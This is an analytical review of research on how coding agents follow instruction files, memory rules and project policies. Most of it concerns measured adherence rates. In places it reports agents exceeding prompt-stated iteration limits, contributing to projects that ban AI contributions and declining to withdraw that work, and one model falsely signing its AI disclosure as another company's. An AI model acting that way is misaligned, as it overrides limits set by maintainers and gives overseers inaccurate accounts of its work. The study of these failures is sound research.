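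Xu and Wu argue that this difference explains why agents follow outdated instruction files. Model makers train their models to rank instructions above tool output, so that a malicious web page or file can't take control of an agent. When an old line in CLAUDE.md conflicts with the current code, the same training favours the old line. In the experiment with 40 projects, Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still followed the file in 86% of its choices in those runs.

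To test the explanation, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's instruction file. It told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code conflict, and to report each conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4% overall. Claude Code went from 7.5% to 94.4%, and Codex, which had almost never matched the code before (0.8%), reached 88.3%. Codex also stopped rewriting working code to fit the file, and the tests then passed in every run.

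This is strong evidence that one standing instruction can reverse an agent's choices, but weaker evidence for the explanation about instructions and tool output, because Xu and Wu never moved a convention between the two. The models may have followed whichever instruction dealt most directly with the conflict. A better test would deliver the same outdated line as an instruction in some runs and as tool output in others. The effect of the emphatic preamble is also unclear. Codex followed the outdated file in 93.9% of its choices without one, so an agent doesn't need a preamble to do this, but Codex was running a different model and Claude might still respond to one.

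This result means a user's private sentence can change how an agent treats a shared file. Claude will usually depart from an outdated project rule for a developer who has Xu and Wu's sentence and obey it for a colleague who doesn't, with nothing in the repository to explain the difference.

The harness can also add competing instructions. Claude Code comes with guidance on commits and pull requests (proposals to merge a change), and Anthropic advises users who write their own rules on these subjects to turn off the built-in guidance. Stating in the file which rule matters most does not help much either. In one task used by Zhang and colleagues, success depended on following the rule given the highest priority in the file, and none of the eight set-ups they tested passed it in any run.

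A model may miss a loaded rule even when nothing obviously competes with it. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the instruction files of 86 tasks. The agent had to put the comment `# @tracked` under the first line of every Python function it added or changed, which no agent would do by chance. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code complied fully in 64% to 78% of sessions, depending on the wording. Two open-weight models in the qwen-code harness stayed below 21%. The harnesses present the file to the model differently, but the models were different too, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from the presentation.

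### Rules kept in memory

When a user asks Claude Code to remember a rule, such as always using one package manager instead of another, it saves the rule in its own notes, not in CLAUDE.md. Many users probably don't realise this. The notes stay on one computer, so the rule doesn't carry over to colleagues or to the user's other machines. Subagents, which the main agent starts for part of a task, normally don't receive the notes either. The index of the notes loads automatically, but the detailed notes enter the context only when Claude opens them. DavidAI311's agent never opened the note it needed, so that note was stored but not loaded.

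Other memory systems search a store of past conversations and insert whatever seems relevant to the current request, so a rule can get lost if the search doesn't find it. Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, point out that a formatting rule such as "include USD" has nothing in common with a question about a particular company, so a search by meaning will tend to miss it. A rule in a project file would be loaded whatever the question was.

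Even when a search finds the rule, the model may not apply it. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with invented work histories in which a user mentions a rule once, in passing. In one, the user remarks that every public endpoint (an address where outside programs can send requests) must have a limit on how often anyone can call it. Later the user asks for a new endpoint for forgotten passwords without mentioning limits. The response passes only if the new endpoint has a limit.

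The researchers' simple memory system, BRIDGE, retrieved the passage containing the rule in all 20 scenarios, but the model applied it in only 35% of them. In 12 of the 13 failures, the user's original words were in the context. LangMem, which stores each fact as a separate entry, reached 80%. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers added conversations on topics close to the rule, which suggests that a separate entry helps mainly when no similar material is present.

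Liu and colleagues then kept the same retrieved text but added a step that picked out any standing rules and put them at the top, which raised the pass rate from 52.6% to 94.7%. A control that used the extra step to write a general summary scored 40.0%, so extra processing alone doesn't explain the gain. On the hardest version of the test, however, the general summary raised the rate from 42.1% to 66.7%, while putting the rules at the top raised it to 78.9%. These are small tests on artificial conversations, and BRIDGE without the extra step scored 35% in one run and 52.6% in another. The large gap between retrieving a rule and applying it therefore matters more than the exact figures.

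Vahdat and Vaezipoor studied user corrections in 71 scenarios from financial analysis and customer support. In each, a user corrected the agent's work in one case, often with a rule about format or method, and the researchers then checked whether the agent applied the correction to a different company. Without memory, the average compliance score was 10%. Retrieving pieces of the old conversations raised it to 55%, and the researchers' full system reached 95%.

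The full system rewrites corrections as short commands labelled as rules. It delivers the general ones at the start, as an invented exchange between user and assistant, and adds others to the system prompt between tool calls, when they become relevant. Vahdat and Vaezipoor conclude that agents follow commands more reliably than descriptions of past corrections, and that the channel used to deliver the commands also matters. Both conclusions are plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate either effect. They built five systems in sequence, which scored 55%, 63%, 70%, 82% and 95%, and most steps changed several things at once. The last step changed the wording, timing, placement and handling of conflicts between users. They also designed the benchmark themselves.

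One of the smaller, more informative comparisons used 54 scenarios in which the whole conversation, including the correction, was in the context, so no search was necessary. The agent scored 69%, and adding the rewritten rules raised this to 90%. Users might reasonably expect an agent to follow a correction they made earlier in the same session, but having the correction in context was often not enough.

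Memory can also preserve a rule that no longer applies. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six remembered statements and let them check the original records behind two of the statements before making a business decision. One statement included a ban on a type of discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the ban. In the main experiment, agents checked that statement's source about one time in five and acted on the outdated ban in 77% of cases. When the experimenter made sure they received the newer record, 145 of 150 decisions followed it.

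This differs from Xu and Wu's experiment, where Claude saw that the code contradicted the file and followed the file anyway. In Nakayashiki's test, the newer record explicitly replaced the old one, whereas existing code contains no notice that a line in CLAUDE.md has been replaced. An agent may therefore correct an outdated memory more readily than an outdated project file, but only if it checks. When agents were allowed four checks out of six, they selected the ban's source 89% of the time, so much of the failure came from being allowed few checks.

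No published study appears to have compared the same rule in memory and in a project file. Zhang and colleagues varied the file name, the harness and the model. The studies of memory compared memory systems with each other or with a conversation. A project file is probably more reliable for a rule that applies everywhere, because the harness loads it without a search. But a memory system that inserts a short command just before the relevant action might do better than a file the model read hours earlier. Existing evidence doesn't show which effect is larger.

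### Policies that the agent has to find for itself

Many teams keep rules in documents written for people, such as a guide for new contributors, but coding agents rarely look for them there. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on 106 real bug reports from 49 projects that had rules about AI-written contributions. Some rules required contributors to disclose their use of AI, and others required them to run certain checks first. When the rule was outside the automatically loaded files, the agents opened the relevant document in 12 of 347 runs. Of the 248 breaches, 242 happened in runs where the agent never opened the document.

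Yang and colleagues also copied the exact rule into AGENTS.md, and used an import to make sure that Claude Code would load it. Disclosure by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code rose from 37% to 77%, and by GPT-5.5 in Codex from 40% to 76%. It didn't improve for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode. For rules that required checks, loading the text made almost no difference. Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 42%. GPT-5.5 ran the checks 92% of the time with or without the rule, so a maintainer might praise its obedience to a document it had almost certainly never opened. (The paper's introduction credits quotation with restoring both kinds of compliance, but its own results support this only for disclosure.)

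Agents in other fields also skip documents they need. *CHI-Bench* (2026) tests agents on healthcare administration and gives them a handbook of policies. Over 6,750 trials, they opened on average 29.3% of the policies that the task required. Opening policies wasn't always enough, since agents had opened 66% of the relevant ones in failures where they made something up.

Customer-support agents did much better in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). In one refund scenario, agents always retrieved the current policy with two of the three tested interfaces, and did so in 29 of 30 trials with the third. An agent handling a refund request has an obvious reason to check what the policy allows, and these agents could look it up with a tool. A bug report gives a coding agent no comparable reason to look up the rules on disclosing AI use. Agents might therefore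 look up some of the rules in a team's contributor guide and never discover others.

### Outside checks and who gets the credit

Anthropic advises companies to put guidance in an organisation-wide CLAUDE.md and enforce rules through settings. Employees can't exclude the organisation's file through the ordinary exclusion setting, but the model may still fail to follow it. A permission setting that denies a command applies whatever the model decides, as does a hook that blocks a commit. A hook that prints a reminder only adds text to the context, which may be why the Hacker News user's hook about running tests had so little effect.

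Users who write "never" in an instruction file may think they have blocked an action when they have only asked the agent not to take it. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules in CLAUDE.md files and finds that only about 4% to 16% have a matching built-in control, depending on how strictly matches are counted. Neither the file nor the agent shows which rules have one.

*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares two systems in which one agent writes code and another reviews it. Both limited each phase to 30 iterations, but one only stated the limit in prompts, while the other enforced it in software. In the first system, the writing agent often exceeded the limit and once reached 67 iterations. In the second, no phase went over. The second result shows that the enforcement worked, but not whether the model would have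 respected the limit without it.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) applies the same idea to whole instruction files, using language models to turn written rules into small programs. Some intercept commands before they run, and others inspect the code the agent has written. If a project forbids `npm run compile` and the agent tries it, ContextCov blocks the command and returns a message with the rule so the agent can try something else. For the few rules that need judgement about a program's design, another model only issues a warning.

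Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects, using GPT-5.2 in OpenCode each time. The share of final changes with no violations rose from 67.0% with the instruction file alone to 88.3% with ContextCov and up to five rounds of feedback. The agent also solved slightly more tasks, 172 against 159, but took about 422 seconds on average, up from 328.

The improvement in compliance is probably real, but its size depends on ContextCov's own checks. The same checks gave the agent feedback and scored the results, so the agent could fix the violations they flagged before being scored. The checks are also sometimes wrong. People who reviewed 384 violations that the checks had flagged in existing code agreed with about 83% of them.

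Sharma also reports that having another language model criticise the work lowered compliance to 50.3%, but that figure is doubtful. For this setup, the results list the same number of clean changes and the same average number of violations under ContextCov's checks as under the critic's own review, although the two methods give very different results for the other systems. The 50.3% may be the critic's score, which isn't comparable with the other two figures.

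The model was the same with and without ContextCov, so the rise from 67.0% to 88.3% is an improvement in the whole system, not in the model. Users can easily miss this distinction. Suppose an agent tries to make 20 commits and has run the tests before 12 of them. One user has a hook that blocks the other eight until the tests have run, so every commit is tested and the system's adherence rate is 100%. A colleague with no hook ends up with eight untested commits. The model's own rate is 60% in both cases, but the first user may recommend it as reliable and the colleague may call it careless.

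The first user could work out how often the model itself followed the rule from the hook's log, which would contain the eight blocked attempts. Few people have a reason to look, because a good outside check prevents the consequences that would have made them notice the breaches.

Checks can also make an agent seem worse than it is. ContextCov applies a strict meaning to unclear rules, so it turns "Use pnpm" into a ban on three other package managers throughout the project. If the author meant the rule for only one folder, the check will reject valid commands elsewhere. A user who sees only the failed commands might blame the model for a mistake in the check.

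## How the instruction file is written and what task the agent is given

Suppose two teams use the same version of Claude Code, and each has a CLAUDE.md that loads correctly, but one file has 40 lines and the other has 400. The usual advice is to keep the file short, put the most important rules first and avoid contradictions, so Claude should follow the rules in the shorter file more reliably. Claude Code warns users at startup when a file exceeds the 200 lines that Anthropic recommends. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* says shared files get too long because every team adds instructions and nobody deletes any, and that the extra text "dilutes adherence" to the instructions that matter. Neither source gives measurements.

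Damon McMillan's May 2026 paper, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, reports the most direct test of this advice. McMillan detected no effect of the file's length on how well Claude followed instructions, but the task Claude was working on made a large difference.

### McMillan's experiment

McMillan gave Claude Code one rule to follow. Every function (a named block of code) that Claude added or changed had to start with the comment `// @tracked`, which, according to the instruction file, an internal audit system needed. Claude could hardly have misunderstood this rule. After each session, a program checked every new or changed function for the comment, so each function counted as one opportunity to follow the rule. In sessions without an instruction file, none of the 1,669 functions had the comment, so the file must account for the comments in the other sessions.

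McMillan varied the file's length, the rule's position, the number of instruction files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule. The rest of the text covered topics common in real CLAUDE.md files. The contradicting passage, in AGENTS.md, banned ordinary comments inside functions.

McMillan tested 23 of the 120 possible combinations, plus one set-up with no file. In each set-up, Claude did each of five coding tasks ten times. These 1,200 sessions used Sonnet 4.6 and a small template for web applications. Another 450 sessions used a larger project or one of two Opus models, bringing the total to 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions.

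| What varied | Versions | Adherence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Line 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md only; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two subfolder files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradiction in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

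None of these differences was statistically detectable. Claude followed the rule least often when the file was shortest, which is the opposite of what the advice implies.

A result like this could mean that length has no effect, or that the experiment was too small to reveal one. To tell these apart, McMillan calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

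The Bayes factor was 0.096 for length and 0.053 for the contradiction, so the data were about 10 and 19 times more probable if these features had no effect than if they had one. These factors depend on the assumed size of the effect, but McMillan tried several sizes and both stayed below 0.23. This is evidence against an effect, although the calculation for length tests for a steady rise or fall and could miss, for example, a best length in the middle.

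The evidence on position and the number of files is weaker because no Bayes factor supports it. McMillan writes that the experiment rules out effects larger than about 6 percentage points for either, but this seems to confuse the margin of error with the largest possible effect. Claude followed the rule 5.9 points less often when it was on the last line than on line 2, with a margin of error of about 5.9 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from zero to nearly 12 points. Adding subfolder files lowered the rate by a similar amount, with similar uncertainty. Putting key rules first may help and at worst does little harm.

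### How far the experiment refutes the advice

McMillan's experiment used a single trivial rule, and other rules may behave differently. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from real projects against agents' commits and found average compliance of 59.8%. Agents followed most of the instructions either always or never. McMillan also tested only Claude Code, with models that Anthropic has since replaced, and each session was a single request with nobody watching.

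The experiment's 500-line limit covers most of the lengths that people actually use, but not the files of several thousand lines that a few large projects keep. McMillan estimates that the 250-line file contained two to three thousand tokens, so the 500-line file probably had well over 3,000 words. Zarzycki found that the median set of instructions in popular GitHub projects has 818 words, and only a tenth have more than 3,010.

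A more serious limitation is that McMillan scored only the comment rule. The added text in the longer files contained other conventions, and the experiment couldn't detect whether Claude neglected those more often as the file grew.

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) provides some evidence that pruning helps. It argues that people rarely delete instructions because they no longer know why anyone added them. It proposes attaching a comment to each instruction explaining its purpose, visible to whoever maintains the file but not to the agent. In a small test on real repositories, pruning files with the help of such comments improved instruction-following by 17.7%. But because this pruning is selective, the improvement may have come from removing bad instructions rather than from shortening the file, in which case Chakrabarti and McMillan could both be right.

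McMillan's conflicting passage banned all comments inside functions but did not mention the audit comment. The audit-comment rule was more specific and gave a reason, so Claude may have treated it as an exception to the ban. When two instructions are equally specific, such as two different indentation widths, no agent can follow both, and a user who cares about the one it doesn't follow will see breaches however good the model is. The advice to avoid contradictions therefore still holds.

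Anthropic also recommends headings and bullet points over dense paragraphs. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models the same lists of rules as plain text, prose, tables, and text with headings and bullets. Headings and bullets had no reliable advantage over plain text for any model, and one open-weight model did slightly better without them. Format generally made little difference. The main exception was Gemini Flash, whose adherence with 80 rules was 10.7 points lower for prose than for plain text, and 15 points lower for tables. A formatting tip that works for a Gemini user may therefore make no difference to a Claude user, since the two Claude models tested handled all four formats about equally well.

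### Following one rule and following all of them

McMillan measured how often Claude followed a single rule. A user with a long file may care more about whether the agent followed every rule, which is much harder. The earlier formula for a session without a breach, *pⁿ*, also works here if *n* is the number of applicable rules and breaches are independent. An agent that follows each rule 97% of the time would follow all 30 rules in a file only 40% of the time. One user of this agent could truthfully say that it almost always follows the rule about tests, and another that it breaks at least one rule in most sessions.

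Chakrabarti tracked instruction files in 1,867 repositories and found that the median file had 39 instructions in its latest version. The number of instructions more than tripled over a file's life. Rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file at once accounted for two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared. The number of rules an agent has to follow may therefore depend on how recently somebody rewrote the file.

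Not every rule applies in every session. Huang and colleagues' coding tasks gave the agent 25 to 35 rules at a time, but on average only about 17 could be scored in each run. At the 85.9% rate of Opus 4.7, the best model, the formula predicts that an agent would follow all 17 in about 8% of runs. Clustering may raise that share, but the agent would still break at least one rule in most runs.

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) reports a similar result for the policies of real repositories. On average, 22.6 policies applied in each run, and agents broke 7.7 of them. Most of the leading agents still produced working code in 75% to 94% of runs. Many runs would therefore satisfy a user who only tests the code, even though a maintainer who checks every policy would find several breaches in them.

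Adding rules makes an agent less likely to follow all of them, even if it remains equally good at following each one. More rules could also make each one harder to follow. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested models on different numbers of simultaneous instructions, including in coding tasks.

As the number of instructions rose to ten, the success rate for each one stayed fairly steady, but the share of answers that followed all of them fell.

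Models do seem to follow each rule less often when they are given more rules. Eliav asked the five models for a short essay that had to satisfy between 10 and 160 rules, such as a word count range, a required closing sentence, and words to include or avoid. A program checked the results. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. No other model followed every rule in more than 2% of essays with 80.

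The formula predicts that Sonnet 5 would have followed all 40 rules in about 77% of essays if it had followed each one as reliably as it did when given 10. It followed all 40 in 24%, so individual rules probably became harder to follow as well. A change in the mix of rules is unlikely to explain this, because the harder rules about structure made up half of the shortest lists and a much smaller share of the longer ones.

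Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, attribute an important part of such declines to growing tension between the instructions. In Eliav's essays, for example, each additional required word leaves less room within the word limit. Two rules in an instruction file can compete in the same way without contradicting each other. An agent told to explain every change and keep its messages short can do both, but only with some care.

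The order of the rules may matter when there are very many. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a 2025 test called IFScale, which gave 20 models up to 500 instructions, each to include a particular word in a business report. With few instructions, the models broke early and late ones about equally often. With 150 to 200, they broke those in the last third of the list noticeably more often than those in the first. This is compatible with McMillan's results on position, since most instruction files have far fewer than 150 rules. With 500 instructions, the best model followed 68%, though current models might do better.

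These figures come from single pieces of writing in which every rule applies at once. Most of a coding agent's rules apply at different times, so it might follow 40 rules better than Eliav's results suggest. The figures also depend on how researchers check the answers. According to Kutomanov, when one team gave models ten instructions, 66% of the answers followed all of them when graded by a model, but only 21% did when checked by a program.

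Zarzycki estimates that about 53% of the statements in a typical project's instructions are rules, and that the rest are descriptions of the project and references such as commands. A team could therefore delete 200 lines of description without removing any rules. McMillan's results suggest that this would do little for adherence, while Eliav's suggest that reducing the number of rules that apply at once could help.

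Cutting rules can also make an agent's obedience seem to improve more than it has. If an agent follows each rule in 97% of sessions, cutting the applicable rules from 60 to 20 raises the share of sessions without a breach from 16% to 54%, even though the agent follows each remaining rule exactly as often as before. It may well still do things that the deleted rules prohibited, but these no longer count as breaches.

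### The task mattered more than the file

The adherence rates for McMillan's five tasks differed far more than those for different versions of the file.

| Task | Functions per session | Adherence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Add an address that reports whether the program is running | 1.0 | 82.6% |
| Build a reusable button | 1.2 | 84.4% |
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% |
| Refactor the sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% |
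| Build an analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 71.3% |

Claude followed the rule 26.2 percentage points less often on the sidebar than on the dashboard, although the two involved similar numbers of functions. The largest gap between file lengths was 7.7 points.

Agents may follow rules less reliably when they change old code than when they write new code, possibly because the existing functions lack the comment and Claude copies the style around it. McMillan does not draw this conclusion, because the sidebar was the only task that mainly involved existing code, and it differed from the dashboard in many other ways. Supporting the conclusion would require several tasks of each kind.

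Adherence also varied by project and model. With the same instruction file, Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule in 67.7% of functions on the small template but 56.7% on Umami, an analytics program with 663 TypeScript files. Without a file, it never added the comment on Umami either. Opus 4.6, though more capable, scored 54.9% on the template, nearly 13 points below Sonnet. An adherence rate measured for one project and model may therefore not hold for others.

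Adherence also changed within sessions. On average, the odds that Claude followed the rule fell by about 5.6% with each further function it wrote. Odds are the probability of following the rule divided by the probability of breaking it. If Claude started out following the rule 70% of the time, this would fall to about 69% after one more function and 57% after ten.

The decline varied widely between tasks. The odds that Claude included the comment fell by about 17% per function on the dashboard and 4.5% on the sidebar, but showed no overall decline on the login system. The fall was steepest in the dashboard's component files, which contain individual parts of a page. Claude included the comment in 98% of the first three functions of a session in these files, but in only 14% from the sixteenth onward. Adherence stayed high throughout in files that define whole pages or their layout.

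McMillan noticed this pattern while examining the data and had not planned to test for it. Such a strong trend is unlikely to be due to chance, and the decline also appeared on Umami and with Opus 4.6. The cause is less clear, because the functions Claude writes late in a session may differ from the early ones. Each session consisted of a single request, so the results don't show what happens over many requests or after compaction.

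In sessions where Claude broke the rule, it typically first did so early, at the fourth function, and it still followed the rule in 55% of the functions after that. A user who checked only the first two or three functions would often have found nothing wrong. Claude's own statements would not have helped much, because it explicitly mentioned the rule in about a tenth of sessions, and in those sessions it still left the comment out of 28% of functions.

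Task size has an even larger effect on the share of sessions without a breach. Of the 1,150 sessions with an instruction file, 756 had at least one breach. The two small tasks produced only 82 breaches in total, so at least 674 of the 690 sessions on the three larger tasks must have had one. A user who asks only for small additions would see no breach in more than four out of five sessions, while one who asks for dashboards and login systems would see a breach in almost every session.

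### How the mix of tasks changes a user's adherence rate

Suppose one user of this agent mostly refactors, so that 80% of the functions come from work like the sidebar and 20% from work like the dashboard. A colleague has the opposite mix. Their expected adherence rates are:

Mostly refactoring: 0.8 × 45.1% + 0.2 × 71.3% = 50.3%

Mostly new features: 0.2 × 45.1% + 0.8 × 71.3% = 66.1%

Both users have the same agent, instruction file and rule, yet the first sees the rule broken in about half of all functions and the second in about a third. This gap of nearly 16 points is slightly larger than the 13.7-point gap between the best and worst of the 12 models Huang and colleagues tested, although that study used different rules and tasks.

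The same arithmetic applies to one team over time. A team that spends the spring building new features and the summer refactoring them could see its adherence rate fall from 66% to 50%. If Anthropic released a new version of Claude Code in June, the team would probably blame the update. It could check by comparing adherence before and after the release, separately for refactoring and new-feature sessions. If only the mix of work had changed, both rates would have stayed the same.

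## Which rules a user writes

McMillan gave Claude the same rule in every session. Real users write different rules, and an agent that always follows one rule may never follow another. Two people can therefore run the same agent on similar tasks and disagree about how reliably it follows instructions simply because their rules differ.

### Properties that affect adherence

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* sorts rules by whether they are explicit, actionable and observable. The table adds three properties that could affect how often an agent follows a rule or how often a user notices.

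| Property | A rule that has it | A rule or text that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit: the file states it directly | "Name test files `test_*.py`" | A sample file that happens to have such a name |
| Actionable: it prescribes a concrete behaviour | "Describe every public function in a comment" | "Care about quality" |
| Observable: the finished work shows whether the agent complied | "Keep the first line of a commit message under 72 characters" | "Run the linter" |
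| Prohibitive: it forbids something or sets a maximum | "Never commit passwords" | "Add an entry to the changelog" |
| Triggered: it applies only on certain occasions | "Run npm test before committing" | "Indent with two spaces" |
| Against the default: the agent would normally do something else | "Return ID numbers as text" | "Return ID numbers as numbers" |

The rule about running tests before a commit is explicit and actionable but not observable, because the commit looks the same whether or not the agent ran them. Among runs that solved their task, *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* found 50.3% of the breaches only in the record of the agent's steps, so someone who reads just the finished code would miss them.

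Prohibitions don't seem harder to follow than other rules. Huang and colleagues found that agents broke rules that forbid something or set a maximum in 20.8% of the cases where they applied, and rules that require an action or set a minimum in 23.8%. Rules of the second kind accounted for 77% of breaches because they came up more than three times as often. The imbalance is probably similar in real files, since Zarzycki found that prohibitions make up an average of 15.8% of a project's directives. Most users will therefore complain mainly about things the agent failed to do.

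Agents have much more trouble following a rule that forbids the task itself. Some of the bug reports that Yang and colleagues gave to agents came from projects that ban AI contributions, and no agent declined to contribute on its own. With the ban copied into AGENTS.md, GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs and the other three agents never did. The researchers then messaged agents that had broken the ban, quoting it and asking them to withdraw the work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew in 7 of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none. Agents did about as badly with rules that reserved a step for a human, although each agent had only nine or ten runs with them.

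These agents were asked to fix a bug that a project rule barred them from fixing, so they could not follow both instructions. The project's maintainer would count nearly every run as a breach, while the person who asked for the fix would probably think the agent had followed instructions.

There is little sign that triggered rules are harder to follow either. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents followed 79.7% of conditional rules and 76.0% of plain commands. But a user may rarely see a triggered rule apply. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* gives each policy a condition, and a typical bug fix met the conditions of only about a quarter of a project's policies. For policies on specialised changes, such as a size limit for data files, the share was 1.2%, so a user could keep such a rule for months without learning whether the agent follows it.

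### What the agent would have done anyway

An agent can score well on a rule that has no influence on it. If it always indents with two spaces, a rule requiring two spaces will have an adherence rate of 100% from the first day. The effect of a rule is the difference it makes to the agent's behaviour:

effect = adherence rate with the rule − rate of the same behaviour without it

Several experiments allow this subtraction. Yang and colleagues tested rules about running checks and disclosing AI use, and *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* covers coding style and commit conventions. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a rule about the format of a program's responses.

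| Rule | Agent | Without the rule | With the rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the required checks | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 92% | 92% | 0 points |
| Run the required checks | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 4% | 8% | 4 points |
| Disclose the use of AI | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 37% | 77% | 40 points |
| Follow the project's coding style | Four models in mini-SWE-agent | 84% | 85% | 1 point |
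| Follow its commit conventions | Four models in mini-SWE-agent | 60% | 87% | 27 points |
| Put responses under a "data" heading | Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-6-sol in Codex | 0% | 97.5% | 97.5 points |

(Except for the rule about responses, "without" means that the rule was in project documents the agents rarely opened, so the true effects may be slightly larger.)

The two rows about required checks could come from two users with the same harness and the same instruction file. One would say that the agent almost always runs the checks and the other that it almost never does, yet the rule made no measurable difference for either, since the 4 points are a single extra run. But after one message saying that it had skipped the checks, GPT-5.3-Codex ran them in all 27 cases.

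Disclosure was harder to correct because GPT-5.3-Codex often named the wrong company, for example by signing its work as Claude. Even after a reminder, it disclosed its use truthfully in only 55% of cases. A user who checked only whether a disclosure was present would have reported much better adherence.

An agent's defaults also depend on the code it is working on. Zhu and colleagues asked four agents to add a feature to a small web program, which required a choice, such as whether to return an ID as a number or as text. Either option passed the tests. With no relevant examples in the code, the agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing examples did the opposite, the agents followed them, again in 359 of 360 runs. A rule that IDs must be numbers would therefore have almost no effect in a new project but could have a large one in a project whose code returns text.

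Agents almost always followed a written rule, even when all the existing code contradicted it. They complied in 59 of 60 runs when the rule was in the task description and, in a separate experiment, in all 60 when it was in the instruction file. Showing them a code sample without a rule worked in only 38 of 60 runs. These results are unusually good, and the conditions were favourable. Each run had one main opportunity to follow the rule, and the example rule that Zhu and colleagues print includes a statement that it takes precedence over existing code. McMillan's comment rule, which Claude never followed by default either, had to be applied across many functions, and compliance was only about two-thirds.

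Huang and colleagues looked for a similar pattern across many more rules. To find the defaults, they ran tasks on nine models without the rule and recorded what most of the models did. They could label 287 of their 642 rules this way, and the other labels came from earlier judgements or from records they couldn't trace. All 12 models in the main test did worse on rules that went against the default than on rules overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 points.

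That comparison understates the gap, because rules against the default made up about half of the overall score. They scored roughly 12 points lower on average than the other half. For Claude Opus 4.7, the scores work out to about 79% for rules against the default and 94% for the rest. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because a second judging model agreed with the first on only 62% of the verdicts in a small sample. But the gap also appeared for all 12 models when only programs did the checking.

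How users choose their rules may therefore explain part of their disagreement. Hashimoto and DavidAI311 both added rules after an agent did something wrong, which tends to fill a file with rules against the agent's defaults. Someone who copies a list of good practices will include many things the agent does anyway. The copied list will probably have a higher adherence rate but change the agent's behavior less.

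A useless rule added after a mistake can seem to work by chance, even if the situation keeps coming up. Suppose an agent makes a particular mistake on 5% of occasions, and the user adds a rule that has no effect. There is still a 36% chance that the agent will avoid the mistake on all of the next 20 occasions, and the user will then naturally credit the rule.

Projects can also have opposite rules about the same default behavior. Among repositories with rules about commit messages, Zarzycki found that 7.5% forbid crediting the AI and about half as many require it. An agent that credits itself by default would look obedient in some of these projects and disobedient in others, even if it had read none of their rules.

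A rule that doesn't change the agent's behavior may still be worth keeping, because it might matter more with a different model. But how often the agent follows that rule is poor evidence that it obeys instructions.

### 2,053 rules from real projects

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* covers a wider range of rules than any of these experiments. The researchers matched 621 versions of instruction files to 6,541 commits that coding agents made while those versions were in effect. The commits came from 268 public repositories, and the agents were Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's Copilot. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions, but most were excluded before the researchers could measure anything.

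| Requirement | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Candidate instruction | 14,902 |
| Explicit | 10,324 |
| Also actionable | 8,726 |
| Also observable | 6,552 |
| Has a script that can check it | 4,123 |
| Has at least one commit to check | 2,053 |

For each rule, a model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten pairs of invented commits. One commit in each pair was meant to follow the rule and the other to break it. The researchers accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and another script agreed with it on most of them. They then dropped half of the rules that had an accepted script, because no agent had changed a relevant kind of file.

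These steps removed many rules about process. Rules about building and running the project made up 8.8% of explicit and actionable instructions but only 2.9% of observable ones. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether agents follow a file's instructions to run the tests.

Very few rules had an adherence rate near the average of 59.8%. Agents followed 1,116 rules (54.4%) in every applicable commit and 766 (37.3%) in none. They followed the remaining 171 (8.3%) in some applicable commits but not others.

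Some differences between groups of rules were also large, but only two held up when the researchers limited the analysis to rules with at least three applicable commits, and then to those with at least five. Agents followed rules about implementation details, such as naming, more often than rules about testing (averages of 63.6% and 49.2% across all rules). Copilot followed its rules more often than Claude Code did (66.0% against 52.2%), but this comparison doesn't adjust for the kinds of rules in each agent's files, so Claude Code may have had harder ones. Rules about the development process averaged only 34.0%, but there were too few to establish that they are harder to follow. Copilot's lead over Codex was also uncertain.

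### How much of the split is real

The median rule applied to only three commits, and the 540 rules that applied to just one could only have rates of 0% or 100%. But chance doesn't fully explain why so many rules were either always or never followed. If agents followed every rule 60% of the time, independently at each commit, about 9% of rules with five commits would be always or never followed. Among rules with at least five commits, the actual share was 86.2%.

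Faulty scripts are a more serious problem because they tend to make the same mistake at every commit. One of the researchers checked a sample of 94 scripts by hand and found that only 67 (71.3%) implemented their rule correctly. The most common fault was treating an example in the instruction file as a requirement. If a file illustrates a naming convention with one particular name, such a script may accept only that name, and the agent will seem to break the rule every time.

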